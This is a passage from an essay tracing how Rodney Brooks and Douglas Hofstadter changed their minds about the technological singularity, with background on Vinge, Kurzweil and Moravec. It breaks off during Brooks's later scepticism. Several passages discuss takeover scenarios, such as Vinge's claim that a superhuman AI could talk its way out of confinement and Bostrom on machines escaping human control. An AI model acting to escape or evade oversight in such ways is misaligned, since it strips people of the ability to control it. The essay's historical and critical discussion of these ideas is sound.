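# Rodney Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter and other AI scientists who changed their minds about the singularity

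## The singularity idea and the two scientists

The technological singularity is a predicted time when machines pass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Novelists, engineers and philosophers have argued over it for decades, and two scientists seem to have changed their minds about it in opposite directions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in 2002 that people and machines would merge, but later publicly scoffed at forecasts of the singularity and AI doom. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted the singularity for decades, but in 2023 he said publicly that AI terrified him.

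It is hard to tell from that outline how far either man changed his mind, because people use "the singularity" to mean different things. Some mean a predicted date, others a mechanism or a fate for the human species, and a person can stop believing in one of these and still believe in the others.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. On a conference panel in 1982, he used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. But Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, a special report for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, date the singularity movement from an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In that essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence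 within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge saw four ways to get there. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might wake up as a single entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He did not think AI itself was the most likely route. Amplifying human intelligence looked much easier to him, since the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems.

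Whichever route came first, he expected a mind greater than ours to be better than we are at designing minds. It would design a greater mind sooner than we could, and that mind would do the same in even less time. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than us would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Readers tend to forget that condition.

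Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and argued that we cannot foresee what follows it, because our old models fail there, much as a physicist's equations fail at a singularity. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had used the same word in conversation. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, but he thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

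Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, made the idea famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the singularity as a merger in which people take machine parts into their bodies and brains until the line between human and machine disappears. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. He told the radio programme Science Friday that by human-level AI he means a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. He predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that by 2045 the machine portion will have extended human minds many millions of times over. Unlike Vinge, who saw a wall across the future, Kurzweil expects enhanced people to keep up with the change.

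Kurzweil's argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it did in 2005. That is good evidence that computing is getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence that people will merge with machines, which would also require a safe, high-capacity connection to billions of living neurons.

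The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had made a similar argument earlier. His article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, starts with the retina, the best-understood large piece of the nervous system. About a million output cells each send the brain roughly ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose a factor in between, 10,000, and estimated the brain's power at 10 trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate supercomputers would match the brain in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

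The multiplier is a guess, but the trend is so steep that raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 delays the date by only about thirteen years at Moravec's rate. The larger uncertainty is software, which the calculation leaves out. Moravec proposed imitating the evolution of animals, giving robots that see and move one new capability after another until they resembled creatures with more and more complex nervous systems. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) called these robots "children of our minds", and he thought we should want them to outdo us, as parents want their children to.

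### Five questions

Each of these writers answered several separate questions at once, and so did Brooks and Hofstadter whenever an interviewer asked them about the singularity. Five questions are enough to place almost everything that either man has said:

1. Is human-level AI possible?
2. When will it arrive?
3. Will it arrive suddenly or gradually?
4. What becomes of people?
5. Should we fear it?

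Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of what a human mind does. Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec all thought it possible, but Vinge also described how he might be wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines in principle. A more practical worry was that a single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers assumed, in which case the computers of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. At the rate of Moravec's trend, closing that gap would take almost seventy years. Vinge feared that the trend would end first, leaving very powerful hardware on which nothing ever "woke up".

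Predicted dates are the easiest claims about the singularity to check and to revise. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he gave 2040, with machines surpassing us by 2050. His forecast had slipped by about twelve years, but people don't generally describe him as having changed his mind about the singularity. Vinge stood by 2030 when IEEE Spectrum asked him again in 2008. That date and Kurzweil's 2029 are both still in the future.

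People who expect machines to become more intelligent than humans disagree about how quickly the change would unfold. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event that set off the singularity, and thought that event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, who later built computer models of the brain's cortex, was one of the technologists whose views Zorpette and Horgan collected in 2008. He expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon, but flatly rejected the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a machine cannot get it just by designing itself a bigger brain, and that exponential growth always runs into limits of matter, energy and time.

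Mind uploading, which is easy to confuse with merger, means copying a person's mind into a computer in the hope of surviving the body. A merged person still has a body, with additions. The standard picture of uploading comes from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, which places the reader in an operating room with a robot brain surgeon and a dormant computer capable of equalling a human mind. Moravec meant this seriously. He was sure that superintelligent machines would overtake us in every field, found the prospect annoying, and wanted a way to keep up.

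Horgan, a science journalist, looked for the neuroscience that mind uploading would need and did not find it. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through chips in their brains, told him that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. This is a serious problem for uploading but a less serious one for merging with machines, since Schwartz's monkeys could already control a machine by thought.

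Machines could also replace people, and Vinge counted physical extinction among the possibilities. He did not believe that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its captors could talk its way out. He did not expect laws to help either, because each advance would bring military and economic advantages that someone else would pursue. Kurzweil is far more optimistic, though he too writes that our survival is in question if we handle the transition badly. Moravec welcomed the end of humanity in its present form. According to Elon University, Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum objected to Moravec's values, and his objection did not depend on whether Moravec's predicted dates were right.

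### Brooks and Hofstadter

Brooks made his name in the 1980s with robots that resembled insects. The standard mobile robot of the time took in a scene through its camera, built an internal model of the room, planned a path and only then moved, often very slowly. Brooks dropped the central model and the planner. He gave his robots layers of simple behaviour, each of which ran directly from sensors to motors. The bottom layer might only avoid obstacles, while a layer above it made the robot wander and could override the bottom one when necessary. If an upper layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. One of these robots, the six-legged Genghis, could climb over rough ground although its program contained no plan for doing so.

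This work led Brooks to the view, known as embodiment, that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. The view went against mainstream AI research when he first argued for it, and was close to Moravec's advice to build minds from the animal level up. Brooks became director of MIT's AI Laboratory in 1997, and in 2002 he published *Flesh and Machines*, which predicted that people would merge with machines. In 2003 MIT combined the laboratory with its computer science laboratory to form the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which Brooks led until 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was its chief technical officer when he wrote about the singularity for IEEE Spectrum in 2008. By then he knew from experience how hard it is to make a robot work in an ordinary kitchen.

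Hofstadter trained as a physicist. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about how a mind could arise from mindless parts, won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction and drew many young readers into AI. He later directed the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition at Indiana University, where his small group wrote programs that make analogies, because he regarded analogy as the core of thought.

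The best known of these programs is Copycat, which he developed in the 1980s with his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell. It works on puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *xyz* change in the same way?" The last letter should move one step forward, but nothing comes after *z*. One literal answer is *xyd*, which replaces the last letter with *d*. A person may instead notice that *xyz* sits at the end of the alphabet as *abc* sits at the start, reverse the rule, and answer *wyz*. Copycat has many small processes that compete to describe the letters, rather than a fixed procedure. Under pressure from the puzzle, one concept can slip into a related one, such as "successor" into "predecessor".

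Hofstadter did not care that a program that handles only strings of letters has no commercial use, because he wanted to know how people think. Most of the field wanted systems that performed well, first by encoding expert knowledge as rules and later by deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Hofstadter thought both approaches missed what was interesting about minds. He worked mostly outside mainstream AI research and had little influence over what the big laboratories did. An online post, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), recalls that his attacks on early large language models (neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) circulated widely and that many readers trusted him on the subject. His authority came from having written the book that taught many people what the question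 was, while Brooks's came from what he had built and run.

### The Singularity Institute

Both men appeared on the platform of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky was then a singularitarian, someone who expects the singularity soon and organises their thinking or work around it. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists "The Singularitarian Principles" among his publications of that year. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, writes that its founders originally wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by its account, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would not automatically share humane values, and most of the institute's research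 turned to that problem. MIRI wrote this history of itself long afterwards, but the account is unflattering, which makes it less likely to be invented.

The institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that grew to more than 800 attendees. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. An announcement on the blog Boing Boing billed Hofstadter, as the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, next to Kurzweil. Being invited did not mean that a speaker believed in the singularity. In the notice *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Todd Davies of Stanford promised a range of thinkers, and said that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Hofstadter's talk as "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". Brooks spoke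 the following year, and called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event".

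## Rodney Brooks predicts a merger of people and machines, 2002–2008

Brooks had been predicting a merger for at least seven years when he gave that talk in 2007. In 2000 the website Edge asked a group of thinkers to name the most important unreported story, and Brooks (2000) answered with *People are Morphing into Machines*. He wrote that reporters always wanted to know whether robots would one day get smart enough to decide that people were useless and take over. He had recently come to think this would never happen, because by then no separate group of people would be left for pure robots to take over from.

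He reached the same conclusion with a longer argument in his book two years later. He said first that people are already machines, then that the machines he knew how to build lacked something that living things have, and finally that people would take the new technology into their bodies.

### People as machines

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) describes the last five centuries as a series of blows to our belief that we are special. Copernicus and Galileo moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin made us cousins of the apes. Computers had been delivering a third blow for about fifty years. Clever people kept naming things that no computer would ever do, then had to name others when computers did them. Brooks's favourite example was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed that no machine would beat him at chess. A program from MIT's AI laboratory did so in 1967.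 Dreyfus then said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion, whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997.

Brooks thought Dreyfus was right about a good deal, including how closely human thought depends on having a body, but wrong to conclude that something was impossible in principle because AI researchers had not done it.

By 2002 people drew the line between themselves and machines at emotions. After losing to Deep Blue at chess, Garry Kasparov consoled himself that the machine had not enjoyed winning. But a robot in Brooks's laboratory seemed to have emotions. Kismet, a robotic head with large eyes and movable features built by his student Cynthia Breazeal, had a drive that its makers called loneliness. As this drive rose, Kismet's visual system gave more weight to anything skin-coloured, so it was more likely to look at a face than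 at a toy. If no face appeared, small annoyances were more likely to make it look frightened or angry. At iRobot, an engineer called Jim Lynch was working in his office when a prototype doll began to cry for its bottle. He could have switched it off, but he ran to find a bottle.

Neither Brooks nor his colleagues believed that the doll had feelings. Brooks asked whether "emotion" might be a word like "flying". An aeroplane doesn't flap its wings or burn sugar in muscles, but nobody says that it only simulates flying.

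Brooks argued that a machine could have real emotions. He reasoned that our bodies consist of molecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry. He calls anything made only of such parts a machine, so people are machines. People have emotions and are conscious, so a machine can have emotions and be conscious, and an exact copy of a living person would have both. A slightly changed copy should still count as a thinking, feeling creature, since every newborn baby differs from every earlier person and counts as one. Brooks thought that if we kept making changes, we might eventually arrive at something in silicon and steel that worked just as a person does.

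The first half of this argument, that some machines feel because people are machines that feel, is hard to resist for anyone who thinks people are wholly physical. The chain of small changes is weaker, because small changes add up, and feeling could fade somewhere between flesh and steel. The philosopher John Searle held almost exactly this view, and thought it absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. Brooks fairly complained that Searle never explained what made neurons special. He also guessed that Searle was afraid of losing human specialness, but that fear would not make Searle wrong. In the end Brooks admitted that the dispute came down to unshakable beliefs, including his own.

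Brooks acknowledged that those beliefs were odd to live with. He could see his children as machines when he forced himself to, but he loved them unconditionally. He compared himself to a religious scientist who keeps two inconsistent sets of beliefs and uses each where it fits.

### The missing "juice"

The robots of 2002 were much less lifelike than animals, which is puzzling if machines can in principle be alive and feel. Genghis could not look after itself for long, and people who met Kismet eventually got bored with it.

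Brooks saw the same pattern in artificial life, a field that models living things in software. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray put a small self-copying program into the memory of a simulated computer that made occasional random errors. Parasites soon evolved that were less than half the length of the original and relied on bigger programs to copy them. Ray and others worked on the system for years, at one point with thousands of computers connected over the internet, but got nothing much more interesting than the first results. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with blocky bodies that could swim, crawl and fight over a green block. They were very impressive, but more than five years later nobody had done significantly better.

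Brooks considered four explanations. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their simulated worlds might be too simple, or their computers might be too slow. Time and ordinary work would fix these problems. The fourth explanation was that everybody had missed something about biology. Brooks favored this one and called the missing thing "the juice".

Brooks thought the juice would turn out to be a piece of mathematics describing something about living systems that biologists can already see but have not recognised. It would not be a soul or a life force, and it would require no new physics. He gave the example of a simulation of falling, colliding objects that leaves out mass. The objects will fall correctly, because everything falls at the same rate, but they will never collide correctly, however fast the computer is. He also imagined an isolated society that had electricity but had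 never thought of computation. If its scientists received a working computer, they could take measurements all over it, but they could not explain what it was doing until they had invented the idea of computation.

He offered no evidence for the juice, and pointed out that he had criticised Roger Penrose for the same thing. But he did predict that once researchers found it for perception, computers would be able to separate objects from their background and recognise objects in general, which no vision system could then do. Deep learning has since made computers good at both, using more layers, more data and much faster chips. Brooks had considered both layers and speed. He wondered whether neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three, but concluded that someone would probably have stumbled on a fix like that already. In vision, at least, the ordinary explanations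 did better than he expected. He also allowed that there might be one juice for perception and others for consciousness or learning, which makes the idea hard to test, because a failure in vision does not refute the rest of it.

Brooks also thought people might not be clever enough to find the juice. His MIT colleague Patrick Winston used to tell students about a pet raccoon that could open mechanical fasteners with its hands. Winston said he had never wondered whether raccoons would one day build a robot raccoon.

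### Implants and the case against Kurzweil

Brooks's evidence for merger was mostly medical. By 2000, thousands of people had cochlear implants, which pass sound electronically to the nerves of deaf people, and doctors had begun trials of retina chips for some kinds of blindness. At MIT, Brooks saw a colleague who had lost both legs step out of a lift on prototype robot legs with exposed wires and circuit boards. People were also getting used to surgery they did not strictly need, such as laser correction of their eyesight.

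He expected people to use the same devices first for repair and later for enhancement. He thought schools would at first ban children from switching on their internet implants during university entrance tests, but that soon afterwards a child without one would have little chance. In *Flesh, robots and God*, an early 2002 interview in Salon, he joked that his children could rebel by getting tongue studs, but their own children would get wireless implants and message their friends while pretending to listen.

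Near the end of the book, Brooks added genetic engineering to his prediction. The Stanford slides *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* reproduce the passage, in which he expects that we will redesign our bodies as we now redesign machines. He wrote that we didn't need to worry about robots taking over, because "We will be taking over from ourselves". Quional, in *Book Review*, gives Brooks's closing message as "The distinction between us and robots is going to disappear."

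The book gave no date for all this. Brooks was bolder in a 2003 column for MIT Technology Review, *Toward a Brain-Internet Link*, which begins with him brushing his teeth and trying to remember who had a hit with "La Bamba". He had no computer in the bathroom, and his mouth was too full of toothpaste to speak to one, so he realised that he wanted a wireless connection in his head. He was starting to think that ordinary people might have one by 2020, but they did not. Experimental brain implants have since gone mainly to people with paralysis, to make up for lost abilities rather than to add new ones.

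Brooks was more cautious about robots. He thought their best immediate use was to let people do physical work from anywhere in the world. Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002) explained that a robot might carry a carpenter's supplies, but it could not cope with surprises or take orders from the foreman, so someone at a distance would have to supply the judgment needed to frame a house.

Brooks was already arguing against Kurzweil in the book. He accepted that computers would match the raw computing power of the brain within a couple of decades, but objected that Kurzweil did not explain what software would turn this power into intelligence. He also thought that Kurzweil neglected the chemistry of the brain, whose neurons are surrounded by hormones and neurotransmitters. The idea of embodiment led him to object as well that Kurzweil neglected how the body shapes and limits thought.

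He also criticized people who hoped that technology would save them. He listed technofuturism and extropianism, a movement that looks to technology to overcome human limits, including death, among the beliefs that comfort people much as religion does, because believers do not have to question them. Although he predicted that people and machines would merge, he doubted mind uploading. He told Salon that our consciousness might be so bound up with our own brains that nobody would manage to upload a mind for three or four hundred years.

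### Replies from Kurzweil and Talbott

Kurzweil's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002), written for Wired, was friendly and agreed with Brooks about most of the philosophers. Kurzweil also answered the objections to his own work. He said the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means studying it closely enough to learn its principles of operation, and that Brooks had hardly discussed this. He expected the same project to reveal the juice, and thought scientists already knew some of its principles, such as self-organisation and massive parallelism. He argued that hormones and neurotransmitters should be easier to model than neurons because they carry much less information. He also thought a roboticist should believe that engineers could give a machine a body, and that a virtual body in a virtual world might do if they couldn't.

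The reply about chemistry is only half convincing. A slow, diffuse signal is easy to simulate once someone knows what it does to the cells it reaches, but Brooks's complaint was that nobody knew this. The reply about software was a plan for finding it, which was more or less an admission that the software was missing. Neither man described what happened next. Large language models, which can do more kinds of mental work than any earlier program, learned from enormous amounts of text rather than from a map of the brain, and they have no bodies.

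Stephen Talbott, editor of the newsletter NetFuture, attacked Brooks from the other side. In an essay also called *Flesh and Machines*, Talbott (2003) accused him of repeatedly asserting that people are machines without ever describing the mechanism. Brooks had written that molecular interactions are "all there is", and Talbott asked what this "all" was. He argued that explanation from the bottom up starts in quantum physics, where physicists have given up concrete mechanical models. If Brooks meant a higher level, where the quantum strangeness averages out, Talbott asked why he should stop at molecules rather than at the living organism. He added that the old puzzles about life turn up again among the molecules. For example, biologists who ask how an organism keeps its form soon have to ask how a protein folds into its shape, and that folding depends on much else in the cell.

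Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Brooks. He defines a machine as anything made of parts that follow rules, and quantum theory has rules, even though they give probabilities. But if everything physical is a machine, calling a person one does not help us decide whether silicon and steel could do the same job. Talbott was right that Brooks could not show how molecules produce a mind, and Brooks had nearly said so himself when he bet that biologists were missing something.

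Talbott also pointed out that Brooks had been unfair to Joseph Weizenbaum. Brooks had quoted a single sentence from Weizenbaum, called his position nonsensical and attributed it to fear, without discussing any of the arguments in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### The 2007 keynote

Brooks took these ideas to the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco, on 8 September 2007. Two people in the audience published accounts. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, understood him to mean that the singularity was a gradual spread of certain kinds of computing through society. Brooks warned against imagining advanced AI in an otherwise unchanged world. He gave the example of the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in the eighteenth century and could not have foreseen aircraft noise or crowded skies.

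Brooks thought an AI emerging by accident was about as likely as someone accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He had also used a 747 as a comparison in 2002, when Salon asked him about a mad genius with a robot. He mentioned the fear that an AI might regard us as we regard chipmunks, and then the possibility that we are not smart enough to build one. By the time one arrived, he said, many people would have implants, and "we and our world won't be 'us' anymore."

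Most of the numbers come from Jonas Lamis's report of the talk, *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* (2007). iRobot had sold more than 2.5 million robots to consumers, and about 1,000 of the 5,000 robots in Afghanistan and Iraq were its PackBots, tracked machines that soldiers used to deal with bombs. Brooks expected demand to keep growing because populations were ageing and work would still need to be done.

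He also did some forecasting of his own, starting from the iPod, Apple's portable music player. He had noticed the pattern in an earlier column, MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004): for $400 a buyer got 10 gigabytes (GB) of storage in 2003 and 20 GB in early 2004. If storage kept doubling every year, then

storage for $400 = 2^(year − 2003) × 10 GB

Brooks told the summit that an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. The formula gives these values:

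| Year | Doublings since 2003 | Storage for $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4 | 160 GB |
| 2008 | 5 | 320 GB |
| 2013 | 10 | 10,240 GB, or about 10 terabytes |
| 2017 | 14 | 163,840 GB, or about 164 terabytes |
| 2020 | 17 | 1,310,720 GB, or about 1.3 petabytes |

His claim about films follows from the formula. By his figures, an 80 GB iPod held 100 hours of video, so the 2020 model would hold about 1.6 million hours, or roughly 800,000 two-hour films.

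The formula held when Brooks presented it in 2007. That month Apple released a 160 GB iPod for $349, exactly the storage the formula gives for that year. The formula failed in 2008. Brooks used the calculation again that year in slides for the fortieth anniversary of the French robotics laboratory LAAS, and he recorded the prices in *Robotics*. The 160 GB model still cost $349 in August 2008. In September Apple was selling 120 GB for $249, equivalent to about 190 GB for $400, but the formula required 320 GB.

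The slides project the trend to 2025, when a $400 iPod would hold 40 petabytes. But the next slide, headed "Exponential Reality", shows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, so Brooks knew that the doubling would stop. He had no way to tell when, and in a 2017 essay he used the same iPod figures to warn against this kind of forecast.

Brooks applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A robot cart at Stanford had covered 20 metres in six hours in 1978 (according to Lamis's account) or 1979 (according to the slides). In 2005 a Stanford car called Stanley won a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Brooks put its run at 200 kilometres in six hours and concluded that the distance had doubled every two years.

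The arithmetic is right. An increase from 20 metres to 200 kilometres is a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings, and 13 doublings in 26 or 27 years is one every two years.

But he had drawn the curve through only two points, which would also fit a straight line or almost any other curve. The cart was also doing a different job from the car, crossing a cluttered space a metre or so at a time rather than following a desert course. The trend could not have lasted. If the distance a vehicle covers in six hours doubled every two years, it would reach 800 kilometres in 2009, an average of 133 kilometres an hour, and 3,200 kilometres by 2013, an average of more than 500 kilometres an hour. The distance figures also do not show how driverless cars would cope with other traffic, which was the useful question after 2005.

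Brooks explained why exponential growth happens better than he explained how long it lasts. In the 2008 slides he lists three causes. Each improvement may make the next one easier, people may aim for a target because a well-known law leads them to expect it, or an industry may benefit from another industry's progress, as robot makers did with computer chips. Kurzweil relies on the first. Brooks noted that this cause was not operating in 1965, when Gordon Moore first described the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If that is right, this growth began without the feedback that is supposed to drive the singularity.

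### The 2008 essay

Brooks's fullest short statement of his position is *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), a four-page essay in the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. He argued that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden "big bang", because it was already evolving alongside us. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, he summarizes the essay as saying that we are all machines and, in particular, all robots. The original is behind a paywall, but Andy Ross has put an edited copy of the special report online, which includes the essay along with articles by Zorpette and Horgan.

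The essay opened with the book's argument that people are machines, and Brooks again concluded that engineers could in principle build a mind like ours. He expected machines to become more intelligent one generation at a time, for ordinary commercial and social reasons, and the singularity to be "a period, not an event". He strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligence would not come before 2030.

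Kurzweil and his colleagues were then expecting it in two or three decades, so the dates overlapped. What separated them was the upper end of the range. Brooks named four abilities that any human-level AI would need:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old child
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. Douglas Hofstadter, whom the magazine questioned for the same issue, doubted that the singularity would come within the next couple of centuries.

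The list is a good one because people can test each item and because the abilities are so ordinary. Children acquire all of them with little or no schooling, and in 2008 no machine had any of them. Brooks chose abilities that depend on living in a world of objects and other people, in keeping with his emphasis on embodiment. But machines have not gained the four abilities together. Large language models now write and converse far better than a four-year-old, though they have never handled an object. Anyone who shares Brooks's view of intelligence has to say either that these models don't really have a four-year-old's language or that a body matters less for language than he supposed.

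Vernor Vinge, who closed the special report, took up two of Brooks's points. The first was that the singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge thought this most plausible if the superhuman intelligence turned out to be humanity and its networks taken together, since there might then be no single new being to notice. The second was that computation may be the wrong way to describe what a brain does. Brooks had made this case in his book, recalling that people had compared the nervous system to a steam engine, a telephone exchange and a digital computer, each the most impressive machine of its day. Vinge admitted that if we are badly wrong about the nature of thought, this problem could block AI, though not every route to the singularity.

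Brooks ended by discussing a machine takeover, and repeated his 2000 argument that there would be no "us" for machines to take over from. He added that people would probably merge with machines before anyone built a standalone superhuman intelligence. He wrote that we need not fear our machines because we will adopt their technology ourselves and "always be a step ahead".

### Whether merger would protect people

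The argument works only if nearly everyone has merged by the time machines can match us. But Brooks himself wrote in 2000 that the first few decades of the century would be a moral battleground over changes to the body, and that some cultures would accept them sooner than others. His example was organ transplantation, which was routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan at the time. He believed that human nature would eventually lead to widespread adoption, but human-level AI might arrive before then.

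Many people might never agree to an implant. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's other large computing laboratory, had met a young man who wanted one to move information in and out of his head. Dertouzos (1999), in *Brain Implants*, thought it a lousy idea and said that anyone with a brain would think twice before tampering with the body's physical core. Discover's *The Brain* (2005) brought up Brooks's prediction for 2020 in an interview about military research. The interviewee had already remarked that uninjured soldiers would probably not want electrodes in their heads.

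People who refuse implants would still be an "us" that others could take over from. In Brooks's own story about the entrance tests, a child without an implant would be worse off once most of the class had one, and would be competing with enhanced people as well as with machines. Perhaps the human species, including its descendants, would be taking over from itself, but among the people alive at the time, some would be taking over from others.

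An engineer can put a new chip into a robot as soon as it leaves the factory, but a surgeon can't put it into someone's head until it has been shown to be safe, and every upgrade may mean another operation. In the LAAS slides, Brooks assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.45 each year. At that rate, an implant five years behind the newest robot has less than a sixth of its computing power for the same money, and one ten years behind has about a fortieth. The merged person would therefore be several steps behind robots on hardware, rather than a step ahead.

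A person merged with machines can lag behind pure machines on hardware as long as the biological part contributes something the machines lack. In 2002 Brooks thought it did, and he called that contribution "the juice". But human-level AI would by definition either have the juice or work without it, so having a brain would no longer be an advantage. Merger would therefore protect people best before human-level AI exists, when they don't need much protection.

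The implants would also have to do much more than the ones Brooks pointed to. A cochlear implant passes sound to a nerve that already carries sound. To keep up with a machine's reasoning, an implant would have to exchange information with the parts of the brain that reason, and Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at Caltech, told Scientific American, "We know very little about brain circuits for higher cognition." Even if a person with a good screen and a fast connection has already merged with machines in every way that matters, as Brooks might argue, there would still be an "us" for robots to take over from, because anyone can be separated from a screen.

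In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers describes the case in which merger would help least. He imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and that everyone goes off to celebrate, leaving the computers on. He puts electronic speeds at six to eight orders of magnitude above ours. At the low end of that range, a million times faster than a person, the machine would get through nearly 8,000 years of thinking by nine o'clock on Monday morning. This overstates the machine's advantage because, as Kuipers points out, a brain makes up for slow parts by using vast numbers of them at once. But even at a thousandth of that speed, the machine would have almost eight years to think, and nobody could have an implant fitted in one weekend.

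Brooks did not expect a sudden takeover. He told Salon that people would build robots one after another over twenty, thirty or forty years, find out what they disliked about them, and add controls when the robots got "uppity". This is a better reason not to fear a takeover than merger is, and it would apply even if nobody ever had an implant. But it assumes that people will notice what is wrong with a robot while they can still fix it, and that whoever notices will have the power to get it fixed. At the 2007 summit, somebody asked Brooks whether it was ethical to develop AI and advanced robots for the US government, which was buying his company's machines for its wars. According to Lamis, he deflected the question and said that scientists must be mindful of the impact of their inventions.

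## Brooks's case against the singularity and AI doom, 2014–2021

In 2008 Brooks told people not to fear intelligent machines because humans would merge with them. By 2014 his reason had changed, and he thought any machine worth fearing was centuries away.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also gave warnings about AI. Brooks replied to the general alarm in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a post he first wrote for Rethink Robotics, the factory-robot company he had founded. He thought people were confusing a real advance in one part of AI with the much bigger job of building a machine that wants things. Deep learning could teach a program to pick out pictures of cats, but the program did not know what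 a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

Brooks suggested that the robot with the most will of its own might be the Roomba, his previous company's vacuum cleaner. A Roomba starts on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles over a patch of floor while its sensors detect the sound of dirt. But it responds to a person as it would to any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house.

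Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such an AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He did not expect faster computers to supply any of this. As an example, he noted that people had been flying winged machines for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do, and that they succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics.

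### The dates

Three years later, IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Brooks changed the question to when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds. He gave 50 to 100 years for a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog, a figure that some accounts wrongly report as his forecast for human-level AI.

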